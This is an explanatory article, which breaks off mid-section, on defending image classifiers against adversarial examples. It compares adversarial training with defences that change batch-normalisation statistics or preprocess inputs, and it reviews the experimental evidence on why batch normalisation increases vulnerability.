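# Defending image classifiers through batch-normalisation statistics and input preprocessing, compared with adversarial training

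## What are these defences, and what does adversarial training do instead?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Image classifiers are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the alteration that fools them is often too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, then put the photograph in a different class.

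Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. It has withstood strong attacks for years, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Other defences need less computation and don't change the training data. Some change the means and variances that a network's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale its internal signals, and others alter the picture before the network classifies it.

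Small changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up. A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With many inputs, the total change can be large even when ε is small. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.1 raise the sum by about 9.6. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are easy to fool because of the same near-linear behaviour that makes them easy to train. Researchers had earlier guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

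### Budgets, accuracies and attackers

Any classifier fails if an attacker can change an image without limit, so a defence needs a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual choice for images: no pixel value may change by more than ε. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest absolute entry. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers commonly allow 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Real attackers don't have to obey this limit, and Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited. They still defend its use because the limit is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic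 attacks.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the budget, so it never exceeds clean accuracy. Nobody can check every perturbation, so published robust accuracies are usually a weaker measure, the share of test pictures still classified correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget.

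A defence's success also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and its defence, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) describes two kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to guide the search for an adversarial example. Score-based query attacks use the probability of each class, while decision-based ones use only the top label.

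An attack of any of these kinds is adaptive if the attacker designed it with the particular defence in mind. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. They borrow from cryptography the principle that a defender may keep a key or a fresh random draw secret, but cannot count on hiding the method, even from an attacker who has no access to the model. They call a defence's success against an attacker who is unaware of it "an absolute bare-minimum".

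### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

White-box attackers mostly follow gradients. Training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on a picture x whose true class is y. The attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise that same loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in a single step:

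x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value must move for the loss to rise. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the limit. Each step takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point near the picture and, on CIFAR-10, used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction therefore carry a pixel value from its original level to the limit. They attacked one adversarially trained network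 in several ways:

| Attack | Attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a second adversarially trained copy | Transfer | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy trained on ordinary pictures | Transfer | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. Transfer attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy barely reduced its accuracy. Among the white-box attacks, 20-step PGD lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than FGSM did.

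Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. A badly chosen step size stalls the search. PGD also fails when a network is so confident that it gives the true class a probability near 1, because the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its classifications.

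AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's proposed remedy, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so they don't need tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and queries the model for its output scores instead of using gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

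Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% against the other version.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there are none. A network's true robust accuracy is therefore at or below the lowest accuracy measured under any attack. For the network in the table, this upper bound is 45.8%; testing with FGSM alone would have given 56.1%. Computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBlack* (2024), which makes it infeasible for networks of practical size. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of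 Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

A stronger attack lowers the bound much more for some defences than for others. For adversarially trained models, the drop tends to be small. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, plain PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But eight of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested lost more than 30 points. A common cause of such large drops is obfuscated gradients, which a defence makes useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Two robust accuracies are comparable only if both come from the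 same strong attack at the same budget. Even AutoAttack may be too weak for an unusual defence, because it was designed for fixed models.

Robust accuracy is an average, so even an exact figure of 90% doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change the classifier's predictions on the most vulnerable images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) addresses this by letting an auditor insert or modify training samples and then attack the resulting model.

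### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the training data. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a deep network, so the procedure approximates both. For each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered pictures and updates the parameters.

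Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network can learn the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. They also found that a network needs enough capacity to become robust. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning every picture to the same class.

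Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per update. Adversarial training with t attack steps adds t more pairs of passes, so each update takes about t + 1 times the computation. Seven steps should therefore take about eight times as much. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, against 780 for ordinary training, a factor of 6.9. Adversarial training raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0.00% to 45.84% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25%. It took even more computation on ImageNet, where two earlier teams had used 128 and 53 high-end graphics processors.

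Some of this extra computation can be avoided. In their "free" method, Shafahi and colleagues used a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the parameters and the image. They trained on each batch several times in a row, so that the perturbation could build up, and reduced the number of epochs to match. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network reached 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than with conventional adversarial training. The eightfold figure alone is therefore not enough to justify the alternatives. But ordinary training has also become faster. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the "free" method still took over ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, when ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively.

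After training, an adversarially trained network needs no extra computation to classify an image. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists other drawbacks of adversarial training: it scales poorly to larger models, persistently reduces accuracy on clean images, and gives protection that does not carry over to kinds of perturbation absent from training.

### Batch normalisation and its two sets of statistics

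Many of the cheaper defences work on a component that developers added to networks for another purpose. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted to speed up training by keeping the signals between layers on a steady scale, and their method matched an existing image classifier's accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. In an image network, each layer produces a stack of channels, every one of them a grid of numbers (activations) that records how strongly some feature appears at each place in the picture. Batch normalisation treats each channel separately. It first computes the channel's mean μ and variance σ² over all positions in all pictures of the current batch. Then it normalises every activation x and rescales the result:

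x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + c)

y = γ · x̂ + β

The small constant c prevents division by zero. Papers usually call it ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the normalisation where that helps.

The μ and σ² of the current batch are its batch statistics. They suit training, but they make the result for one picture depend on which other pictures share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output of a finished network to depend on the input alone, so at test time they used fixed values that represent the whole training set. Most software estimates these stored statistics during training with a moving average, which Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, give as:

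stored μ ← λ · stored μ + (1 − λ) · batch μ

stored σ² ← λ · stored σ² + (1 − λ) · batch σ²

The momentum λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the stored value. With λ = 0.9, a stored mean of 2.0 and a batch mean of 2.6 give a new stored mean of 2.06. Some papers instead define momentum as the weight on the new batch, τ = 1 − λ, so a momentum of 0.1 in one paper can be the same setting as 0.9 in another.

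Switching from stored to batch statistics can remove a feature without changing any weight. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2.0 and a stored standard deviation of 1.0. Normalising an activation of 3.2 with these statistics gives (3.2 − 2.0) / 1.0 = 1.2. If the current batch has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in that channel, normalising with batch statistics gives (3.2 − 2.6) / 1.2 = 0.5. With a learned scale of 1 and a shift of −1, the outputs are 0.2 and −0.5. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which removes the feature when batch statistics are used but not when stored statistics are used.

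Stored statistics are estimates, and they can be inaccurate even without an attack. Wu and Johnson trained an ImageNet network that normalised over two pictures at a time. Its error rate was 35.5% with the moving average and 32.0% when they recomputed the statistics from 10,000 pictures after training. An attack may create a further mismatch, because the stored values describe clean pictures and perturbed pictures can have different means and variances inside the network.

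### Four groups of cheaper defences

Of these defences, recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics changes the classifier least. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) replaces a trained network's stored statistics with those of the test batch and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The method requires no retraining, but an operator who receives images one at a time has too little data to estimate the statistics reliably.

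That limitation led Awais and colleagues to redesign the normalisation layer, creating RobustNorm. Defences in this group change the normalisation formula. Developers must then train the network once on clean images in the ordinary way, but they don't need to generate adversarial examples.

Input transformations change the image and leave the network as it is. Athalye and colleagues write such a defence as f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is a preprocessing step whose output stays close to its input. Defenders often use JPEG compression for g, in the hope that it removes the adversarial perturbation along with other fine detail. Some transformations are random, so that the attacker cannot predict exactly what image the classifier will receive. Fine detail can also help the classifier recognise unperturbed images, and Zimmer and Karame note that strong settings often reduce accuracy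 on them.

Purification also changes the picture before classification, but it computes a correction for each input, either by optimisation or with a generative model trained on clean pictures. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from methods that adapt the model during use, in which they include changes to batch-normalisation statistics. Purification avoids the extra computation of adversarial training but adds computation each time the model is used. In their measurements, seven such defences took between 4 and 518 times as long to classify a picture as the same network without them.

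## Does batch normalisation itself make a network easier to attack?

Defences that change the batch-normalisation statistics or replace the layer are based on the idea that batch normalisation makes a network easier to attack. Researchers can test this by training the same network with and without the layer, then attacking both versions.

### The same networks with and without the layer

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, mainly used VGG networks, plain stacks of convolutional layers that don't depend on batch normalisation. They trained the networks on ordinary pictures and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Their budgets look larger than they are because they rescaled the pixel values, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they allowed about 4/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and about 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Benz,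 Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, ran similar tests at 1/255 and added ResNets, whose shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. In the table, the rows at 1/255 come from Benz and colleagues and the other two from Galloway and colleagues.

| Data and network | Budget | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
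|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 4/255 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 2/255 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| SVHN, VGG-11 | 1/255 | 95.4% | 96.3% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1/255 | 91.9% | 93.7% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 49.3% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 71.6% | 76.5% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy and lowered PGD accuracy in every row. Benz and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine pairs of networks they compared, and again with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. Galloway and colleagues also attacked four pairs of ImageNet networks trained by others, and the versions with batch normalisation scored 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points lower. Adversarial examples transferred between networks gave consistent results, so the greater robustness of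 the networks without batch normalisation was probably not just an effect of gradient masking.

Batch normalisation lets developers use higher learning rates and train deeper networks, but neither made up for the lost robustness in tests by Galloway and colleagues. They raised the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 for the batch-normalised networks and trained networks with and without the layer for up to 350 epochs. With eight layers, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.6% without batch normalisation and 40.6% with it. With 13 layers, the figures were 40.3% and 28.5%. Deeper VGG networks would train only with batch normalisation, and those with 16 and 19 layers reached 28.9% and 30.0%. Going from eight to 13 layers also reduced robustness, leaving the 13-layer network without batch normalisation no more robust than the eight-layer network with it.

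That drawback may be specific to these networks. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and saw no loss of robustness with depth in those without batch normalisation. In those with it, larger training batches reduced robustness at depths of up to about 25 layers.

### Weight decay and the number of pixels

Galloway and colleagues also examined a conjecture that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. If this held for every network, high-resolution classifiers would be fragile whatever their design. They suspected that the training method caused the effect and that weight decay, an older technique, would remove it.

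Their argument starts from a linear classifier with weights w and bias b. Its score for a picture x is

w·x + b = ‖w‖ · d(x)

where d(x) is the signed distance from the picture to the boundary between the classes. If training makes ‖w‖ large, a correctly classified picture gets a high score, and so almost no loss, even when it lies close to the boundary. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights. Scores then stay small, and training keeps moving the boundary away from the pictures.

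They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 pixels across to 56, 84 and 112. Without weight decay, a linear classifier's accuracy under FGSM was 53.9% at the original size, about a third of that at 56 pixels and about a tenth at 84. With a penalty chosen for each size, it stayed within 4% of its original value, at little cost in clean accuracy. They then attacked a network with two hidden layers, one of which could have batch normalisation, using 100 small gradient steps:

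| Picture width | Weight decay | Accuracy under attack, without batch normalisation | Accuracy under attack, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | No | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 84 | No | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 56 | Yes | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | Yes | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Adding weight decay and removing batch normalisation have different effects, though Galloway and colleagues describe the remedy as substituting one for the other. Without weight decay, accuracy falls as the picture grows, whether or not the network has batch normalisation. Adding weight decay nearly eliminates this fall in both cases, but batch normalisation still lowers accuracy by about 22 percentage points at both picture sizes. The enlarged digits contained only copied pixels, so the result may not extend to photographs whose extra pixels hold new detail.

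### Fragile features

Galloway and colleagues suggested that batch normalisation makes a network easier to attack because normalising every batch to the same mean and variance discards information about how far apart the pictures lie. Benz and colleagues instead think it helps the network learn features that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse.

They take their definitions from earlier work on such features. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is a function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if

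E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which means that on average its sign agrees with the label. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is fragile. For example, a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs could be fragile, because an attacker can add or erase it without exceeding the budget.

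Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images in which only fragile features matched the labels. With batch normalisation, the network began to learn after about 25 epochs, while without it accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. They also built a dataset in which the robust features pointed to one class and the fragile features to another. The network with batch normalisation at first followed the robust features, choosing their class for about 80% of images, but later relied more on the fragile ones. The network without batch normalisation followed the robust features throughout.

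Benz and colleagues also measured how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes direction after adding a little noise. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, and they take a higher similarity to mean that the learned features are more robust. Batch normalisation lowered the similarity throughout ordinary training. Most other choices, including the network's width and depth, made little difference. Strong weight decay raised the similarity early on but left it slightly lower at the end, so the benefit that Galloway and colleagues found on digits may not carry over to convolutional networks.

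### Statistics that no longer fit

Awais and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between the stored statistics, which describe clean images, and the signals that attacked images produce. When they passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a trained ResNet-20, the means and variances differed from the stored values, and the mismatch tended to appear in the same channels across batches.

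If this explanation is right, networks that store no statistics should resist attacks better. Awais and colleagues tried three alternatives on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. One had no normalisation. Another used layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from each picture separately. The third used Fixup, a way of scaling the initial weights so that a deep residual network can train without normalisation layers.

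| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 92.1% | 23.8% | 23.7% |
| None | 82.9% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| Layer normalisation | 89.4% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Fixup | 91.4% | 39.0% | 17.9% |

The PGD results match the prediction, and the gap is wider relative to clean accuracy. PGD accuracy was 26% of clean accuracy with batch normalisation, 34% with layer normalisation, 35% with no normalisation and 43% with Fixup. Awais and colleagues write that the alternatives always outperform batch normalisation under attack, but their Carlini–Wagner results contradict this. Fixup had the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under Carlini–Wagner.

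Their PGD attack was probably weak as well. It reduced a batch-normalised ResNet-20's accuracy to zero only at budgets above 0.05, or about 13/255. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a ResNet-20 with almost the same clean accuracy, 92.3%, using a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. At 8/255, that attack succeeded on every picture the network had classified correctly. A stronger attack might therefore shrink the differences between normalisers in the table or change their ranking.

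### Which explanation fits better?

Under both explanations, a network should become more robust without batch normalisation, so the comparisons with and without the layer can't show which is right. Normalisers that store no statistics provide a better test. They should also reduce robustness if normalisation in general helps a network learn fragile features, but not if outdated statistics are the whole problem.

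Benz and colleagues tested three of them: layer normalisation, instance normalisation (which treats each channel of each picture separately) and group normalisation (which treats channels in groups). This time the attack limited the overall length of the perturbation, to 0.25, rather than the change to each pixel. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had 29.2% robust accuracy with no normalisation, 9.2% with batch normalisation, 10.8% with instance normalisation, 7.2% with layer normalisation and 6.4% with group normalisation. Every normaliser lowered robust accuracy in all seven combinations of network and dataset.

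This conflicts with the results of Awais and colleagues, in which layer normalisation did slightly better than no normalisation. However, their network without normalisation learned the task poorly, reaching a clean accuracy of 82.9% against 92.2% for the ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues. A network that has learned less may have fewer fragile features to exploit. The comparison by Benz and colleagues is therefore fairer, and it implies that stored statistics are at most part of the cause.

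Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tested the mismatch directly. They refitted the stored statistics of a normally trained ResNet-20 on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 and changed nothing else. If the attack had worked mainly because the statistics described clean images, the refitted network should have resisted better. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was between 0.1% and 0.4%, compared with 0.2% before. Robust accuracy did not improve at smaller perturbation budgets either.

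They then let the network learn new values for the scale γ and shift β as well, by adversarial training of those parameters alone. Robust accuracy rose to 29.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.3%. The scales and shifts make up only 0.15% of a ResNet-20's parameters; Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, gives a typical share of under 0.2%. At test time, the layer multiplies each channel by

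γ / √(σ² + c)

and this factor was lower on average after the retraining. Walter and colleagues infer that the network had switched off some of its fragile features. The fragile-feature explanation accounts for this more easily than the mismatch does, although new statistics and new parameters worked much better together than either did alone.

One result still supports the mismatch explanation, and the other explanation doesn't predict it. Awais and colleagues measured higher accuracy under attack when they normalised with the attacked batch's statistics, which leaves every learned weight unchanged. The results may differ because Walter and colleagues fixed the new statistics before running AutoAttack, so the attack could take them into account.

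Batch normalisation's effect is less clear when images are damaged by something other than an attack. Benz and colleagues found that networks with normalisation coped better with fog and contrast changes but worse with random noise. The mismatch explanation suggests the opposite for fog and contrast, because both should also shift the means and variances inside a network. Galloway and colleagues also found that batch normalisation made networks cope worse with noise, but in their tests it reduced accuracy under contrast changes by 4.4 points in one network and raised it by 4.9 in another.

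### Amplification, a more recent explanation

The factor γ / √(σ² + c) is another possible cause. When a channel's stored variance is small, the layer multiplies the channel's signal, and any perturbation in it, by a large number. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines this effect through the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can amplify a change in its input. The paper reports that limiting the spectral norm of the convolutional layers may achieve little if the batch-normalisation layers remain unlimited. Removing the batch-normalisation layers made the networks more robust but noticeably reduced their test accuracy.

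Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the amplification can grow exponentially with depth. They studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in a network's output to the change in its input that caused it. For every depth m, some choice of weights makes this constant at least C·e^(am), where C and a are positive and don't depend on m. This holds even if no layer's weights can lengthen a signal and the network has no nonlinear activations, so the growth must come from the normalisation.

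The proof uses two almost identical inputs, each a matrix of numbers. Some columns of the first are exact combinations of others, and a tiny perturbation breaks this dependence in the second. The perturbation adds a component that the first input never gains, and repeated normalisation enlarges it layer by layer until the two outputs are far apart. A simple linear classifier on top can then put the two inputs in different classes.

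The theorem describes a worst case. In the simulations by Soleymani and colleagues, the constructed pairs moved apart exponentially with depth, but random nearby pairs did not. The theorem also assumes that the layer computes its statistics from the current input. A trained network that uses stored statistics multiplies each channel by a fixed number, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

Soleymani and colleagues found a related pattern in a batch-normalised ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. Noise that added new directions to the image's matrix of pixel values reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise that only rescaled the existing ones. This matches the theory, but comparing types of noise on one network can't show how much of the difference is due to batch normalisation. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack.

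### Is removing the layer a defence?

Leaving out batch normalisation raises robust accuracy at small budgets, but the resulting networks are still easy to attack. At 1/255 on ImageNet, a quarter of the usual budget, the ResNet-50 without the layer classified only 2.2% of attacked pictures correctly, and a larger budget can only lower that figure. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture lost nearly half its accuracy at 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget. By contrast, the adversarially trained ResNet-20 of Walter and colleagues kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at the full 8/255.

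Removing batch normalisation can also lower clean accuracy and slow training. The ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 4.9 percentage points of clean accuracy, more than it gained under attack. Awais and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth for networks without normalisation, and the fully connected networks of Galloway and colleagues needed 40 epochs of training instead of 10. Fixup avoids much of the loss in clean accuracy, but it isn't a strong defence either. A WideResNet (a wider kind of ResNet) with Fixup in place of most of its batch-normalisation layers had 20.3% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 2/255, compared with 14.9% for the standard version.

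## What happens when the statistics are recomputed from the test batch?

To test the mismatch explanation, Awais and colleagues normalised each test batch of 128 images with that batch's own means and variances. They ran the experiment on five datasets with five attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps) and MIM (which also carries over part of each step's direction to the next). The network was a ResNet-18 for ImageNet and a ResNet-20 for the other datasets. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for stored statistics and the second for batch statistics.

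| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.2 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 7.7% → 69.3% | 6.9% → 46.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 93.7% → 93.6% | 1.5% → 32.3% | 2.2% → 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1% → 87.2% | 23.1% → 46.6% | 23.7% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.02 | 68.9% → 58.7% | 7.3% → 18.5% | 8.8% → 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7% → 63.5% | 4.4% → 19.0% | 3.4% → 21.0% |

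Accuracy under attack rose in all 25 combinations of dataset and attack. Clean accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100, and barely changed on the other three datasets. The BIM and PGD results never differ by more than one point, so the five attacks are less varied than they look.

Other networks gained too. On CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy rose from 29.1% to 55.1% for a ResNet-50 but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for a VGG-16. Awais and colleagues suggest that VGG networks gain less because their design predates batch normalisation or because they have more parameters.

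More recently, *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) showed that a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 shifts both the means and the standard deviations of a network's internal features, averaged over 512 channels. The mismatch explanation requires such a shift, but finding one doesn't prove that it causes the misclassifications.

Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, tried a similar defence on MNIST and measured 69% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, compared with 23% for a baseline network. The baseline seems to have had no batch normalisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the statistics. Goel considered 69% too low to justify testing the defence against PGD.

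### Adversarially trained networks and small batches

Adversarial training exposes the stored statistics to attacked images, so Awais and colleagues expected batch statistics to help adversarially trained networks less. On CIFAR-10, switching from stored to batch statistics raised accuracy under PGD attack by a relative 101.7% after ordinary training and 30.5% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the relative gains were 153.4% and 38.1%.

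These relative gains exaggerate the difference, because an adversarially trained network starts from a higher accuracy. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so a 100% gain would have raised it above its clean accuracy. The gap was also much smaller under Carlini–Wagner, where the CIFAR-10 gains were 71.7% and 57.3%.

Adversarial training may not remove the mismatch completely either. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) compares the two sets of statistics in an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The means had almost converged by the end of training, but the variances still differed on some channels. Training with the stored statistics for the last ten epochs improved robustness under some training strategies.

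Awais and colleagues also found that accuracy fell towards zero as they made the test batches smaller. With a single image, the layer subtracts each channel's average over that image, which removes any information about how strongly the channel's feature appears in the picture overall. In a layer with only one value per channel, that value equals its own mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the layer outputs the learned shift β whatever the image shows.

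### What the attack was aimed at

An attacker who knows that the model uses batch statistics would include the batch means and variances in the gradient calculation. If the researchers instead made their adversarial examples against the stored statistics and then switched the model to batch statistics, they carried out a transfer attack. The higher accuracy may then only mean that the examples transferred badly.

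Awais and colleagues don't specify which of these they did. They describe calculating the statistics from an "adversarially perturbed validation batch", which fits both. In the documentation for their code, they add only that the attacks come from AdverTorch, a library of standard attacks that works with either setting. Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae give the same explanation for the vulnerability in the later journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (2023).

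Researchers differ on whether to generate adversarial examples with stored or batch statistics, and the choice can matter. *Bag of tricks for adversarial training* compares two well-known methods of adversarial training, one using stored statistics and the other batch statistics. This difference, together with differences in weight decay and the attack's starting point, changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5%.

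Results on other undefended networks also suggest that the attack was weak. At a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, it left a VGG-11 with 63.6% accuracy and the VGG-16 with 53.7%. Benz and colleagues measured 56.1% for a batch-normalised VGG-16 at 1/255, a fifth of that budget. On ImageNet, Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 0.5% accuracy at 1/255, whereas Awais and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 4.4% at 2/255. Differences in training may explain part of this, but an attack that fails on so many images against an undefended network will also overstate the robustness of a defended one. The 46.6% on CIFAR-10 is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack on the network with batch statistics could lower it considerably. Walter and colleagues, who fixed their refitted statistics before running AutoAttack, found almost no robustness left.

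The experiment also assumes that the attacker alters every image in the batch. Suppose an attack moves the mean of one channel from 2.0 to 2.6. If all 128 images shift, the batch mean is 2.6 and the layer corrects for the shift. If only one image shifts, the batch mean is 2.0 + 0.6/128, or about 2.005, and the layer treats the attacked image almost as it would with stored statistics. If the method works by correcting the mismatch, it should give little protection against a lone adversarial example among ordinary images, which is the more likely situation for a public service.

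### Attacking an image without touching it

Batch statistics make the result for one image depend on the others in its batch, so an attacker can change how somebody else's image is classified without altering that image.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) developed such an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network during use so that it copes with new conditions, such as fog or a noisy camera. Its simplest form is the same switch to batch statistics, made for a different purpose. Many other methods begin with that switch and also update the learned scales and shifts.

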